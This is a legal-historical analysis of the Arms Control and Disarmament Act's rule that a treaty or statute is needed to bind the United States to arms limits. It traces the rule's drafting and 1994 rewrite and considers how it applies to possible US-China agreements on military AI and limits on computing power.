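# The Arms Control and Disarmament Act's requirement of a treaty or statute for arms limits, and its application to AI agreements

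## What is the rule, and what kinds of agreement does it distinguish?

One sentence of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, a United States statute of 1961, requires either a treaty with the Senate's consent or an act of Congress before the government can obligate the country to cut or cap its own forces or weapons. That rule now also bears on whether a President, acting alone, could bind the United States to an agreement with China to limit AI.

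The United States and China have begun to make loose agreements on AI. In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Two months later, in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC that they shared the view that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

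Some senators want much more. Shortly before the September summit, seventeen Democrats wrote to Trump about standards for developing and testing advanced models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying any agreement between the two sides. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release on the letter from the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation, describes the goal as a "formal agreement". The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in the development of advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

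On the wording of the 1961 Act, whether the President can act alone depends on whether the agreement is legally binding and whether what it limits belongs to the armed forces or their armaments. As far as anyone has disclosed, the Shenzhen understanding creates no legal obligation, and a President can reach that kind of understanding alone. A binding cap on AI weapons looks much more like the kind of commitment Congress reserved a say over. A binding cap on how much computing power a commercial company may use to train a model is harder to classify, because a company's data centre is not obviously an armament.

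### The text and where it stands

The sentence is now section 2573(b) of title 22 of the United States Code, the official arrangement of federal statutes by subject. In the Act itself it is section 303(b), and it was part of section 33 until the Act was renumbered in 1998. It is called the "approval requirement" here.

In plain words, no official may take an action under this Act or any other that would commit the United States to shrink or cap its forces or weapons to a degree that matters militarily, unless the commitment comes through the Constitution's treaty procedure or Congress passes a law authorizing it. The key phrases, as they stand in GovInfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government's online edition of the Code, are these:

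- "obligate the United States": the rule concerns commitments. A President who retires old bombers to save money has reduced American armaments without obligating the country to do so.
- "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments": a freeze at present levels counts as well as a cut. The Act has a definitions section, also in GovInfo's *Title 22*, in which Congress defined "arms control" broadly, as covering "armaments of all kinds", but left "armaments" itself undefined.
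- "in a militarily significant manner": Congress added this qualifier in 1994, and it leaves trivial limits outside the rule.
- "further affirmative legislation": the 1961 Act cannot itself serve as the authorization, and neither can silence from Congress.

Congress last amended the section in 1998, when it replaced an agency director with the Secretary of State and added subsection (c), on private firearms. No 2025 or 2026 law appears to have changed the approval requirement. Civic Source's *Policy formulation*, a copy of the section dated March 2026 and current through Public Law 119-73, has the same wording, as does Counsel Stack's *Policy formulation*.

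That evidence may not cover Public Law 119-60, the annual defense authorization act of December 2025. PolicyRisk's *Policy Formulation*, a copy from April 2026, carries the release label "119-73not60", which appears to mean that the editors had not yet incorporated that law. An amendment could plausibly have been made there, since the latest law listed in the government's compilation of the whole Act, U.S. Congress (2021), *Arms Control and Disarmament Act*, is the defense act of December 2021. There is only indirect evidence that the 2025 law left the approval requirement unchanged. The Government Publishing Office updated its compilation of a related statute, U.S. Congress's *Arms Export Control Act* (2025), to 18 December 2025 but left the 1961 Act's compilation at 2021. It would probably have updated both if the defense act had rewritten the requirement. None of these copies can show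 what Congress may have done after the spring of 2026.

The 1961 Act created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) to advise on arms control policy and manage American participation in negotiations. The 1998 law removed the agency's director from the text, and Congress merged the agency into the State Department in 1999. The Secretary of State now holds its functions, including primary responsibility for arms control talks.

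### Two meanings of "treaty"

The word "treaty" has two meanings, which can confuse readers of the approval requirement. In international law, it means any binding agreement between states, as in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but American courts and the executive branch generally accept it as a statement of customary law on many matters. In American constitutional usage, "treaty" has a narrower meaning: an agreement that the President ratifies after two thirds of the senators present have consented, under Article II. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for Congress, explains both meanings and uses the narrower one.

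So China can consider an agreement a treaty, and the agreement can fully bind the United States under international law, without going to the Senate. A document's title alone doesn't show whether it is binding either. For example, at the September summit the two governments agreed to sign a "memorandum of understanding" on military crisis communications, and a text with that title could be binding or nonbinding.

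American statutes have not always distinguished the two senses of "treaty". In *Weinberger v. Rossi* (1982), the Supreme Court interpreted a law that banned a form of discrimination except where a "treaty" permitted it, and read the word to include agreements that the Senate had never approved. The approval requirement is hard to read that way because it refers to the President's treaty-making power under "Article II, Section 2, Clause 2 of the Constitution", the clause that requires the Senate's consent.

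### Four forms of commitment

Mulligan cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of U.S. international agreements are executive agreements, which are binding agreements that the executive branch concludes without sending them to the Senate as treaties under Article II. The Constitution does not mention them, but Presidents have made them since the 1790s and the Supreme Court accepts them as valid. They differ widely in the source of the President's authority to make them, which is the difference that matters for the approval requirement.

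The executive branch negotiates and signs an **Article II treaty**, and the President then submits it to the Senate. If all hundred senators vote, thirty-four can block it. The Senate can also consent on conditions, which the President must accept to ratify the treaty. In an early case, the Senate insisted on suspending an article of the 1790s Jay Treaty that let Britain restrict American trade with the British West Indies, and Britain ratified without objecting to the change.

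A **congressional-executive agreement** rests on ordinary legislation, so it needs a majority in each house of Congress rather than the two-thirds vote in the Senate that a treaty needs. Congress can authorize the agreement before or after it is negotiated. The CLOUD Act of 2018 gave the executive branch advance authority to conclude data-sharing agreements with foreign governments that meet a list of criteria. Congress approved the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada in 2020, after it had been negotiated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023), Congress can also do both, by permitting the executive branch to negotiate and sign an agreement and then voting again before it takes effect. Congress used this form as early as 1792, when it authorized the postmaster general to arrange the exchange of letters and packets with foreign postmasters.

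The President makes a **sole executive agreement** without Senate consent or authorization by statute, relying on powers the Constitution gives directly to the office. In the Litvinov Assignment of 1933, for example, the Soviet Union purported to transfer to the United States its claims to certain assets, and the Supreme Court later upheld the President's authority to make the arrangement. A President's authority to make such agreements is secure where the power is exclusively presidential, as with the recognition of foreign governments. Where the Constitution leaves the power in doubt, Mulligan writes, a court may consider Congress's position, and an agreement that Congress opposes is much weaker legally than one it has tolerated.

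A **nonbinding commitment**, or political commitment, creates no obligation under international law, though a government that breaks one can lose trust and damage its reputation. After the September summit, the White House said that China had agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. This pledge is probably nonbinding, since Wu's report mentions no binding instrument behind it. If there is none, China could buy less without breaching a treaty. The President can make or receive such promises without a vote in Congress. Congress still learns of some of them, because since September 2023 a federal statute has required agencies to follow coordination and transparency procedures for some nonbinding instruments as well as for binding agreements.

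Not every agreement is easy to classify. Some executive agreements draw their authority from an earlier treaty, as when the United States acquired its naval base at Guantánamo Bay under a treaty of 1903. The Senate has already consented to the earlier treaty, so disputes tend to be about how much that treaty authorized. Agreements that Presidents have defended by citing a mixture of powers are harder to classify. The Obama administration, for example, based its authority to join the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement partly on existing statutes that let it carry out the agreement's terms but did not expressly authorize a new international agreement. Scholars who defend this practice say the President must already have the domestic power to implement the agreement, the agreement must require no change in domestic law, and Congress must not have expressly opposed it. The last condition is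 an obvious problem for arms limits because of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, which Congress enacted in 1961.

An agreement can bind the United States toward other countries without changing the law that American courts apply. Many treaties and executive agreements contain provisions that courts will not enforce until Congress implements them by statute. A treaty that capped the training of AI models might oblige the government to restrain American companies without giving it new legal power over them. The approval requirement concerns the international obligation, so a President who obtained that approval could still have to return to Congress for the domestic law.

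The table shows what the approval requirement means for each form of agreement when it covers a militarily significant limit on American forces or armaments.

| Form | Who must agree besides the President | Binding in international law? | Effect of the approval requirement on an arms limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Yes | Allowed |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress, by ordinary legislation | Yes | Allowed, if the legislation authorizes the limit |
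| Sole executive agreement | Nobody | Yes | Not among the allowed routes |
| Nonbinding commitment | Nobody | No | Outside the rule, since it creates no legal obligation |

The entry for sole executive agreements is worded cautiously because Congress barred actions under "this chapter or any other Act", and an agreement based on the Constitution alone is arguably not an action under any Act. The entry for nonbinding commitments depends on reading "obligate" to mean only legal obligation.

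## Why did Congress write the rule in 1961 and change it in 1994?

Congress put the approval requirement in the 1961 law that created ACDA, apparently to stop Presidents from limiting American arms by agreements they made alone. The wording suggests this purpose, and government lawyers who cited the floor debate in 1972 read it the same way. It is much less clear who asked for the clause. In 1994 Congress rewrote it, still allowing approval by either treaty or statute, but exempting limits too small to matter militarily. The bill's statement of purposes does not explain the new wording, so any account of the reasons is partly guesswork.

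### An agency that many senators distrusted

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged ambitious disarmament proposals but agreed on almost nothing. *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, by the law professor David Koplow, recounts how Congress and successive Presidents meanwhile fought over who should direct American policy. Two Democratic senators, Hubert Humphrey and John F. Kennedy, wanted a government body that worked only on arms control, and Kennedy asked Congress to create one after he won the presidency in 1960.

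Supporters presented the agency largely as a way to fix disorganization. In *Creation of U.S. Agency for Arms Control and Disarmament*, a speech of 8 September, Senator Edmund Muskie (1961) blamed the Soviet Union for most of the failure to reach agreements, but he also thought the United States had often come to the talks badly prepared, with its departments at odds and nobody in charge of settling the policy. The new agency would do the research and coordinate the departments, under the Secretary of State's direction. Muskie did not mention the proviso or the President's power to make agreements.

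On the same day, Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, proposed an amendment to remove the agency's authority to conduct, support or coordinate studies of disarmament. The Senate rejected it by 46 votes to 43, according to Voteview's roll-call record, *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 177*. Koplow reports that the bill itself passed with large majorities, so opponents seem to have objected more to what the agency might do than to its existence.

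The Senate passed its bill, S. 2180, that day. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held hearings on the House bills, H.R. 7936 and H.R. 9118, from 24 August to 7 September (*To establish United States Arms Control Agency*, 1961). It issued its report on H.R. 9118 on 12 September, and that bill became law two weeks later. The approval requirement could have been added at any of these stages, or one of the bills could have contained it from the start. The later accounts of its purpose do not name a sponsor.

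### What the 1961 clause was for

Section 33 of U.S. Congress' *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) required the agency's Director to prepare recommendations on arms control policy for the President and other officials. Congress added the approval requirement to the same sentence after the words "Provided, however", which is why lawyers call it a proviso. Advice cannot obligate a country to do anything, so the requirement would have been pointless if it had concerned only the Director's advice.

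Without the proviso, a President who had signed an arms agreement could have cited other parts of the Act to argue that Congress had already approved it. Congress declared that the agency should look toward "ultimate world disarmament". It allowed the Director, under the Secretary of State, to communicate with foreign governments in order to negotiate. It also defined arms control to include the elimination of armaments under international agreements. The proviso rules out the President's argument by requiring "further" legislation. Similarly, the Director could plan inspection systems freely but could put them into effect only "as authorized by law". The agency could therefore prepare an arms agreement in detail, but Congress had not agreed in advance to be bound by it.

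The main guide to what members of Congress said in 1961 is a June 1972 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions state the executive branch's view of the law. *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) advised the White House on whether Richard Nixon could observe two arms agreements with the Soviet Union while they awaited approval. It says Congress meant the proviso to keep the President from "acting on his own" in arms limitation, and cites pages 20,308 and 20,309 of the *Congressional Record* for 1961. Muskie's speech is on page 18,754, so the cited debate took place later in September, probably when the House took up its bill or when the two chambers settled the final text.

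OLC quoted nothing from those pages, and its account of the purpose helped the President, because OLC went on to argue that Nixon was working closely with Congress and so was not doing what Congress had feared. Still, the President's own lawyers are unlikely to have invented a purpose that restricts presidential power, so their summary is decent evidence that someone in the debate described the clause as a check on Presidents acting alone. It doesn't show how many members shared that view or whether anyone disputed it.

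Koplow, writing later, also infers that Congress wanted to rule out arms agreements made on the President's sole authority because members were suspicious of ACDA, but does not cite the debate for this. One of the two provisions Koplow offers as signs of that suspicion, a sentence about private firearms, was not added until 1963. The close vote on Goldwater's amendment does support the broader view that members distrusted the agency.

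But distrust of ACDA cannot fully explain the clause, because it also covered action under "any other law", which includes agreements that the State Department or the Pentagon might negotiate without ACDA. That breadth fits OLC's account better. On that account, Congress was worried about commitments by the executive branch as a whole, and creating the agency gave it an occasion to address them.

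The clause also affected the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties. A President who wanted to limit arms without the Senate's two-thirds vote would need a law, which the House would have to pass. House members may have wanted the clause for this reason. The bill that became law was a House bill, but that is weak evidence because it does not show who drafted the clause. Neither OLC nor Koplow attributes the clause to the House's concern for its own role.

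### The attempt to narrow it in 1963

Within two years, a Senate committee tried to narrow the proviso. ACDA had asked Congress for more money and simpler security checks on its contractors. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1963) added its own proposed amendments to the Act, including one that replaced "this or any other law" in the proviso with "this Act". The committee called the proviso "an essential safeguard" in its report, but feared that the original wording might "by inadvertence venture into constitutional questions" beyond the Act's subject.

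The committee said the safeguard would stay the same in substance, which is hard to accept. The 1961 Act set up an agency to study, advise and help negotiate, and nobody needed the Act to bind the country to an arms limit. If the rule had covered only actions under that Act, a President could have avoided it by relying on another statute or on the Constitution.

Congress did not adopt the change. The amending law of November 1963 added only the firearms sentence to section 33, which kept "any other law" until 1994, according to the earlier text that Counsel Stack reproduces. A failed amendment is weak evidence of what a legislature wants, since members drop proposals for many reasons, including bargains over unrelated matters. But it does show that some members of Congress knew how broad the 1961 wording was. The Senate committee that handled the Act had also noted in a printed report that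 the clause might conflict with the President's constitutional powers.

The 1963 report also supports Koplow's description of a wary Congress. ACDA had wanted authorization for whatever sums were "necessary and appropriate". The committee instead proposed $20 million for two years, so that Congress would have to keep reviewing the agency's growth. After what it called "organized pressures" in favor of the 1963 bill, the committee also proposed to bar ACDA from spending that money on domestic propaganda for bills about the agency's work.

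### The 1994 rewrite

In June 1993 a Senate bill proposed abolishing ACDA and moving its functions to the State and Defense departments, according to that year's Congressional Record index entry, *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. The entry also lists a competing bill to strengthen the agency, S. 1182, whose text appeared on 1 July. On 3 July President Clinton decided to keep the agency. In a letter to Congress, Clinton (1994), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, recalled deciding after a review to "strengthen and revitalize" ACDA for the period after the Cold War. He credited the pending legislation to the leadership of Senator Claiborne Pell, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee.

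S. 1182 was titled the Arms Control and Nonproliferation Act. Provisions with the same name then became part of a much larger State Department bill, the U.S. Senate's *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1994 and 1995* (1994), which the Senate passed on 2 February 1994. Section 808 of that bill already had the approval requirement in its present wording, which Congress enacted on 30 April as section 709 of Public Law 103-236. The wording therefore came through the Senate and was not a last-minute compromise with the House.

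The Senate said these provisions were meant to strengthen ACDA and improve congressional oversight of its work. Neither purpose explains the new wording, and an exemption for minor limits is somewhat at odds with closer oversight. If members recorded a reason, it is most likely in the Foreign Relations Committee's report on S. 1182, filed in November 1993, or the 1994 conference report on the final bill.

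The table compares the two versions phrase by phrase.

| Part of the rule | 1961 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A proviso to the sentence on the Director's advice | A separate subsection with the heading "Prohibition" |
| Actions covered | "under this or any other law" | "pursuant to this or any other Act" |
| Kind of commitment | "to disarm or to reduce or to limit" | "to reduce or limit" |
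| What the commitment limits | "the Armed Forces or armaments of the United States" | The same |
| Minimum size | None | "in a militarily significant manner" |
| Treaty route | "the treaty making power of the President under the Constitution" | The President's treaty-making power "set forth in Article II, Section 2, Clause 2" |
| Statute route | "further affirmative legislation" | "the enactment of further affirmative legislation" |

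The requirement that a limit be militarily significant is the change with the clearest practical effect. Read literally, the 1961 text required a treaty or a statute even for a binding promise to scrap a single obsolete gun. Congress may have wanted to avoid voting on such small agreements. The drafters may also have borrowed wording that senators already knew, since the Senate used the same phrase in declarations attached to arms treaties. The new words help Presidents, who can now argue that a limit is too small to need approval. Congress included no test of military significance in the section.

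The 1994 citation of Article II, Section 2, Clause 2 weakens an argument that OLC made in 1972. Relying on the looser wording of the original, OLC noted that the proviso didn't demand a treaty, only action "pursuant to" the President's treaty-making power. It reasoned that because the President alone negotiates treaties, the power must include some authority to make temporary arrangements while a treaty awaits approval. That is harder to sustain now that the statute cites the clause requiring the Senate's consent. The citation doesn't rule the argument out, because Congress kept the words "pursuant to" and still described the power as the President's.

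The drafters may have had in mind the 1972 opinion or *Weinberger v. Rossi*, with its broad reading of "treaty". Or the Foreign Relations Committee, which handles treaties for the Senate, may simply have wanted the Senate's power spelled out. All three explanations fit the text, and nothing in the bill favors one over the others.

The change from "law" to "Act" is harder to interpret. The Constitution and treaties are law, but "Act" normally means a statute. On its face, the 1994 version covers less than the 1961 version but more than the committee's 1963 proposal, which would have covered only actions under the ACDA statute. A President's lawyer could argue that Congress had addressed the committee's earlier concern by leaving the President's constitutional powers outside the rule.

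This one word is poor evidence that Congress had changed its mind. "This or any other Act" is a stock phrase in American bills, and a drafter could have used it without intending to change the meaning. It would also be odd for Congress to exempt agreements made on the President's authority alone, which were apparently its main target in 1961, without saying so more explicitly. The word's legal effect remains open to argument.

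The added words "the enactment of" probably remove an ambiguity. Congress often expresses its views in resolutions that never become law, and someone might have argued that one of these counted as "affirmative legislation". That argument has been very weak since 1994, because a measure is enacted only when it becomes law. The change is consistent with Congress wanting to keep control over the approval of arms limits by statute, but the drafters may only have been making explicit what everyone had assumed.

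Dropping "disarm" probably changed little, because a country that disarms also reduces its armaments. Congress had not rejected the word, since the Senate's bill kept "disarmament" in the preceding subsection, on the advice the Director was to prepare, and left in place the 1961 Act's aim of "ultimate world disarmament". The deletion could matter only in combination with the new requirement of military significance. The old text required approval for giving up any class of weapon altogether, however minor, while the new text applies to a complete ban only if it is militarily significant.

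Moving the rule to a separate subsection in 1994 also had modest legal value. Lawyers sometimes read a proviso as limiting only the sentence it is attached to, which in 1961 concerned the Director's advice. The phrase "any other law" was already a good argument against that narrow reading, and the move removed the basis for it. Congress kept the phrase "Armed Forces or armaments" and did not add a definition, although the same Senate bill stated a goal of preventing the spread of "high-technology conventional armaments".

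### The firearms clause and the new section number

In 1963 Congress added a sentence to section 33 stating that nothing in the Act authorizes interference with individuals' lawful use of firearms. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought the Act had never given that power, but wanted to rule it out explicitly to reassure "sportsmen and others". The 1994 rewrite left the sentence out, and Congress restored it in 1998 as subsection (c).

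Section 33 became section 303 on 1 April 1999, the day ACDA merged into the State Department, but the wording of the approval requirement did not change. A legal opinion that refers to "section 33" may therefore concern either the 1961 text or the 1994 text, depending on its date. OLC's 1972 opinion, for instance, interprets the 1961 text, which made no exception for militarily insignificant limits and did not cite the clause requiring the Senate's consent.

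## Which commitments count as obligations to limit armed forces or armaments?

A legally binding cap on American nuclear warheads needs a treaty or a statute, but a President's expression of hope for fewer warheads does not. Most proposals fall between these two cases, and whether the approval requirement applies to them depends on how broadly four phrases are read: "obligate the United States", "reduce or limit", "Armed Forces or armaments of the United States" and "in a militarily significant manner".

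"Obligate" probably covers only legal duties. "Reduce or limit" very likely covers freezes and bans on future weapons as well as cuts, but probably not most rules about how forces behave. It is much less certain whether privately owned goods can be "armaments of the United States". There seems to be no official test of what is "militarily significant".

### "Obligate the United States"

On the narrow reading, a commitment obligates the United States only if breaking it would violate international law. The broad reading also includes legally nonbinding promises that the government makes to another country and keeps in practice.

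Bunn and Rhinelander took the narrow view in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (1997). George Bunn had been ACDA's first general counsel, and John Rhinelander had been legal adviser to the delegation that negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union. They were looking for ways to continue arms control while the Senate and the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, held up treaties.

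Governments have limited arms through reciprocal unilateral measures, in which each announces its own steps without signing anything. In 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would dismantle more than 3,000 shorter-range nuclear warheads, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps. No legislature voted on these steps. Bunn and Rhinelander thought the American steps complied with the Act because they did not obligate the United States to do anything. The drawback was that either government could easily change its mind. Bunn and Rhinelander also thought the Act allowed political commitments, even written and signed ones, as long as these created no obligations under international law.

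Both men wanted arms control to continue while the Senate was blocking it, so they had a reason to read the Act narrowly. Bunn had expected piecemeal progress for decades. In his 1970 article *Missile Limitation*, he predicted "a continuing series of agreements" rather than one comprehensive treaty.

But the wording supports them. Congress could have barred any action that reduces American forces, or any promise to reduce them, but it used the word "obligate", which in a sentence about treaties and legislation most naturally refers to a legal duty. A wider meaning would also be hard to apply, because presidents sometimes announce cuts in the hope that a rival will follow, and nobody could say exactly when such an announcement became an obligation.

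Congress has also tended to respond to nonbinding arms cuts by asking for information. When the Senate approved START II, a treaty with Russia on nuclear cuts, in 1996, it attached a condition that would apply if the Duma rejected the treaty and the President wanted to make cuts anyway. As Bunn and Rhinelander describe it, the President would have to consult the Senate and submit a determination that the cuts were in the national interest, but the Senate did not insist on a vote. This is only modest evidence, because the condition also covered cuts that the United States might make on its own, which nobody thinks the Act forbids.

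The best argument for the broad reading is that a promise can reduce an arsenal whether or not it is legally binding. If Congress wanted to stop Presidents from limiting American arms on their own, it would be odd to let them avoid the rule by writing "intends to" instead of "shall". Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, point out that international law is often enforced through reciprocity and reputation. Nonbinding agreements therefore often work much like binding ones. The paper also found that most of the consequential international agreements of the last three administrations before the study were nonbinding, and that the form was attractive partly because it needed no approval from Congress.

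Another section of the Act gives some support to the broad reading. It requires the executive branch to report each year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control promises. According to GovInfo's text of the section, Congress extended this duty in 1999 to "obligations undertaken in" certain "agreements or commitments", including the Missile Technology Control Regime. That regime is a set of shared export guidelines with no legal force, so Congress has used "obligations" at least once for promises that aren't legally binding. In the same section, it wrote "binding commitments" when it wanted to be more specific.

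This isn't enough to overcome the ordinary meaning of "obligate". The 1999 change came five years after the current wording of the approval requirement, and it concerns reports on foreign governments. In December 2022, Congress passed a law directly addressing nonbinding agreements, which required the executive branch to disclose some of them but did not require approval. The narrow reading is better, although it leaves a large gap in the rule.

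### How lawyers tell binding from nonbinding

Under the narrow reading, the need for approval depends heavily on whether a document is legally binding, which can be difficult to establish. Bunn and Rhinelander warned that the distinction "is not always clear" and that a court might well find a so-called political commitment to be legally binding. A President who intended to avoid the approval requirement could therefore still be subject to it.

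The State Department applies a published test, found in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). An undertaking is an international agreement only if it meets four criteria:

- **Intention.** The parties must be states, state agencies or intergovernmental organizations, and they must intend the undertaking to bind them under international law. If the document doesn't mention which law governs it, the department presumes that international law does.
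- **Significance.** Minor or trivial undertakings don't count, even in legal language.
- **Specificity.** The terms must normally be precise enough for someone to judge whether a party has complied. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too vague. Intention matters more than precision, though, and some very general articles of the United Nations Charter are binding.
- **More than one party.** If a President promises money to a country after an earthquake, that is not an international agreement.

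Form is a fifth factor, but only as evidence of what the parties intended. Signatures and a date of entry into force suggest a binding agreement, while their absence suggests the opposite. Spoken agreements can also qualify, so an understanding between two leaders can be binding even if nobody signed it. The agency that makes a spoken agreement must put it in writing.

Negotiators' choice of words is the main sign of whether they intend a text to be legally binding. In a submission to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, the United States said it reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, an older State Department guide, advises negotiators to write "participants" instead of "parties", and "should" or "intend to" instead of "shall" or "undertake". It also suggests stating, where useful, that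 the document isn't legally binding.

Many governments use the word "will" to show that a promise is nonbinding, but State Department lawyers don't regard it as decisive and recommend avoiding it. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence with different ideas of its legal effect, so the guide advises both sides to confirm to each other that they intend no legal obligation.

In most cases, the State Department's Assistant Legal Adviser for Treaty Affairs decides whether a document is an international agreement. The executive branch is therefore the first to decide a question that may determine whether the approval requirement applies to it.

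The regulation is a good guide to what "obligate" means in practice, but the department wrote it to govern the reporting of agreements to Congress. That leaves an important gap because, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, a unilateral commitment can occasionally be legally binding even though it isn't an agreement. The Act's approval requirement covers any "action" that would obligate the country, not just agreements, so a President who legally bound the United States, by a public declaration to the world, to scrap a class of missile could violate the Act without signing anything. Reciprocal unilateral measures stay outside the rule only if each announcement is a statement of policy. In the regulation, the department also warns officials to check whether a supposedly unilateral promise is part of a larger bargain.

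International lawyers are still working out the effects of nonbinding documents. The International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject wrote in a first report, published in 2024, that such documents can have some legal effects. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, announced that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. The American government objects to the project's title because it wants to reserve the word "agreement" for binding texts.

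In the same submission, the United States stated that a nonbinding instrument does not need approval from Congress. That is the executive branch's general position, and the submission does not discuss arms limits or the 1961 Act. Congress may not learn of a nonbinding arms limit, because such a limit could easily fall within the reporting rules' exemption for instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

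### "Reduce or limit"

A binding promise to destroy a hundred bombers is clearly an obligation to reduce armaments. It is harder to decide whether a promise counts if it leaves every existing weapon in place.

**Freezes.** "Reduce" already covers cuts, so "limit" would be almost useless if it did not cover freezes. A narrow reader could object that a country gives up nothing by staying where it is, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel came close to conceding in 1972 that a freeze is a limit. One of the agreements that Nixon wanted to observe before its approval barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The Office wrote that someone could describe observing it as "an obligation to limit" American arms. It dismissed this as a "technical argument", but it relied on other grounds and never claimed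 that a freeze was not a limit.

**Bans on future weapons.** A commitment not to build a future weapon probably counts as an obligation to limit armaments. The opposing argument is that nobody can limit armaments that don't exist, and that "armaments of the United States" means weapons it already has. On that reading, a President would need Congress to retire existing weapons but could agree alone to give up the next generation, which Congress is unlikely to have wanted. The reading also conflicts with the usual meaning of the words in arms control. *Arms Control and Disarmament*, an encyclopedia article, describes limitation and reduction pacts as restricting the "mobilization, possession, or construction" of forces and equipment, and a ban on construction applies mostly to weapons that nobody has built yet.

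The narrow reading is stronger for rules on use and movement. The Act defines arms control as the "identification, verification, inspection, limitation, control, reduction, or elimination" of forces and armaments under international agreement, but the approval requirement covers only two of these, reducing and limiting. A lawyer could reasonably infer that inspections and rules of conduct are arms control that needs no approval under the Act. The inference isn't conclusive, because the requirement also omits "elimination", and destroying every weapon of some type surely reduces armaments.

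The Act's original research program also supports the narrow reading. Congress listed the limitation and reduction of armaments as one subject for study, and the prevention of war by accident or miscalculation, including through better communications, as another. Bunn and Rhinelander likewise accepted executive agreements on a crisis hotline, notice of missile launches and avoiding dangerous encounters between warships, all of which presidents made without legislative approval.

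The best argument for the broad reading is that Congress wrote "limit the Armed Forces", not "limit the size of the Armed Forces". If the United States promised to keep its navy out of the South China Sea, it would have as many ships as before, but most people would still say it had accepted a limit on its forces. The 1961 research list included reducing and eliminating armaments in particular areas, such as space and underwater regions, so Congress knew that a limit could apply to one place.

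A sensible test is how much military capability a rule takes away. A rule that warships must keep a safe distance from each other lets a navy keep all its ships and use them for nearly all the same purposes. But a rule against ever firing a certain missile removes the missile's purpose, even if the country can keep it in storage, and a lawyer could fairly call that a limit on armaments. Governments may take promises about use seriously. Bunn and Rhinelander listed promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries in the African and South Pacific nuclear-free zones among the treaties that needed the Senate's approval. That doesn't prove the 1961 Act required treaties for these promises, since a President may choose the treaty form for other reasons.

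**Limits on ingredients.** In a 1994 agreement, the United States promised Russia that it would never again use its production reactors at Hanford and Savannah River to make plutonium for weapons. Bunn and Rhinelander considered the agreement legally binding but wrote that it did not obligate either country to reduce or limit its arms. They took a similar view of the agreements to help Russia store and dismantle its warheads, which made cuts more likely but did not require them.

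Their conclusion about plutonium is defensible, but they give no argument for it. A promise to close reactors would cap the arsenal of a country with no plutonium to spare, while a country with plenty could keep building warheads. An agreement about an ingredient could therefore limit armaments in practice when the ingredient is scarce and essential. If the lost production had no military importance, that might also have kept the 1994 agreement outside the rule.

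### "Armed Forces or armaments of the United States"

Congress did not define "armaments", so lawyers have to infer its meaning from the surrounding provisions. The definition of arms control refers to "armaments of all kinds", and the 1961 research program mentioned nuclear, missile, conventional, bacteriological, chemical and radiological weapons as examples. A type of weapon that nobody had imagined in 1961 would almost certainly count as an armament.

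The phrase "of all kinds" widens the range of armaments, but it doesn't make everything with a military use an armament. Another section of the Act, on information that agencies must give the Secretary of State, lists "armaments, ammunition, implements of war, or military facilities" as separate items, then adds programs involving "technology with potential military application", according to GovInfo's text. If "armaments" already included all technology with a military use, Congress would not have needed the additional words.

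That is the best argument for a narrow reading, under which armaments are weapons and perhaps the equipment that fires or carries them. The broad reading would also include other war material, such as military radars and command systems. Its supporters can answer that drafters often use overlapping words to avoid leaving anything out. They can also point to "Armed Forces", since a limit on the army's radars might count as a limit on the army even if radars aren't armaments. So the exact meaning of "armaments" may matter little for equipment the military owns and operates.

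The meaning of "of the United States" matters much more for private property. On the narrow reading, armaments "of the United States" are those that the government owns or its forces control. The phrase "obligate the United States" supports this reading, because the national government takes on international obligations, and "the United States" should have the same meaning when it appears again a few lines later. On the broad reading, "the United States" means the country, so the phrase would also cover privately held weapons.

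A practical argument supports the broad reading. American companies build most of the military's weapons, and a missile may belong to its manufacturer until the government accepts delivery. If ownership were decisive, a President could promise that no American factory would ever build another missile and claim that the promise didn't concern armaments of the United States, even though the armed forces would run out of missiles. The better view is that a promise counts if it limits what the American military can have, even when the rule applies to a private factory.

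This reasoning does not extend to every private weapon. A fighter jet that an American company builds for a foreign air force is an armament, but not obviously an armament of the United States. A hunting rifle is even less likely to count as one. The Act's clause protecting the lawful use of private firearms is weak evidence of what "armaments" means. Arguably, Congress would not have needed the clause if the Act reached only government weapons, but the clause restricts what agencies may do under the Act and was meant as reassurance.

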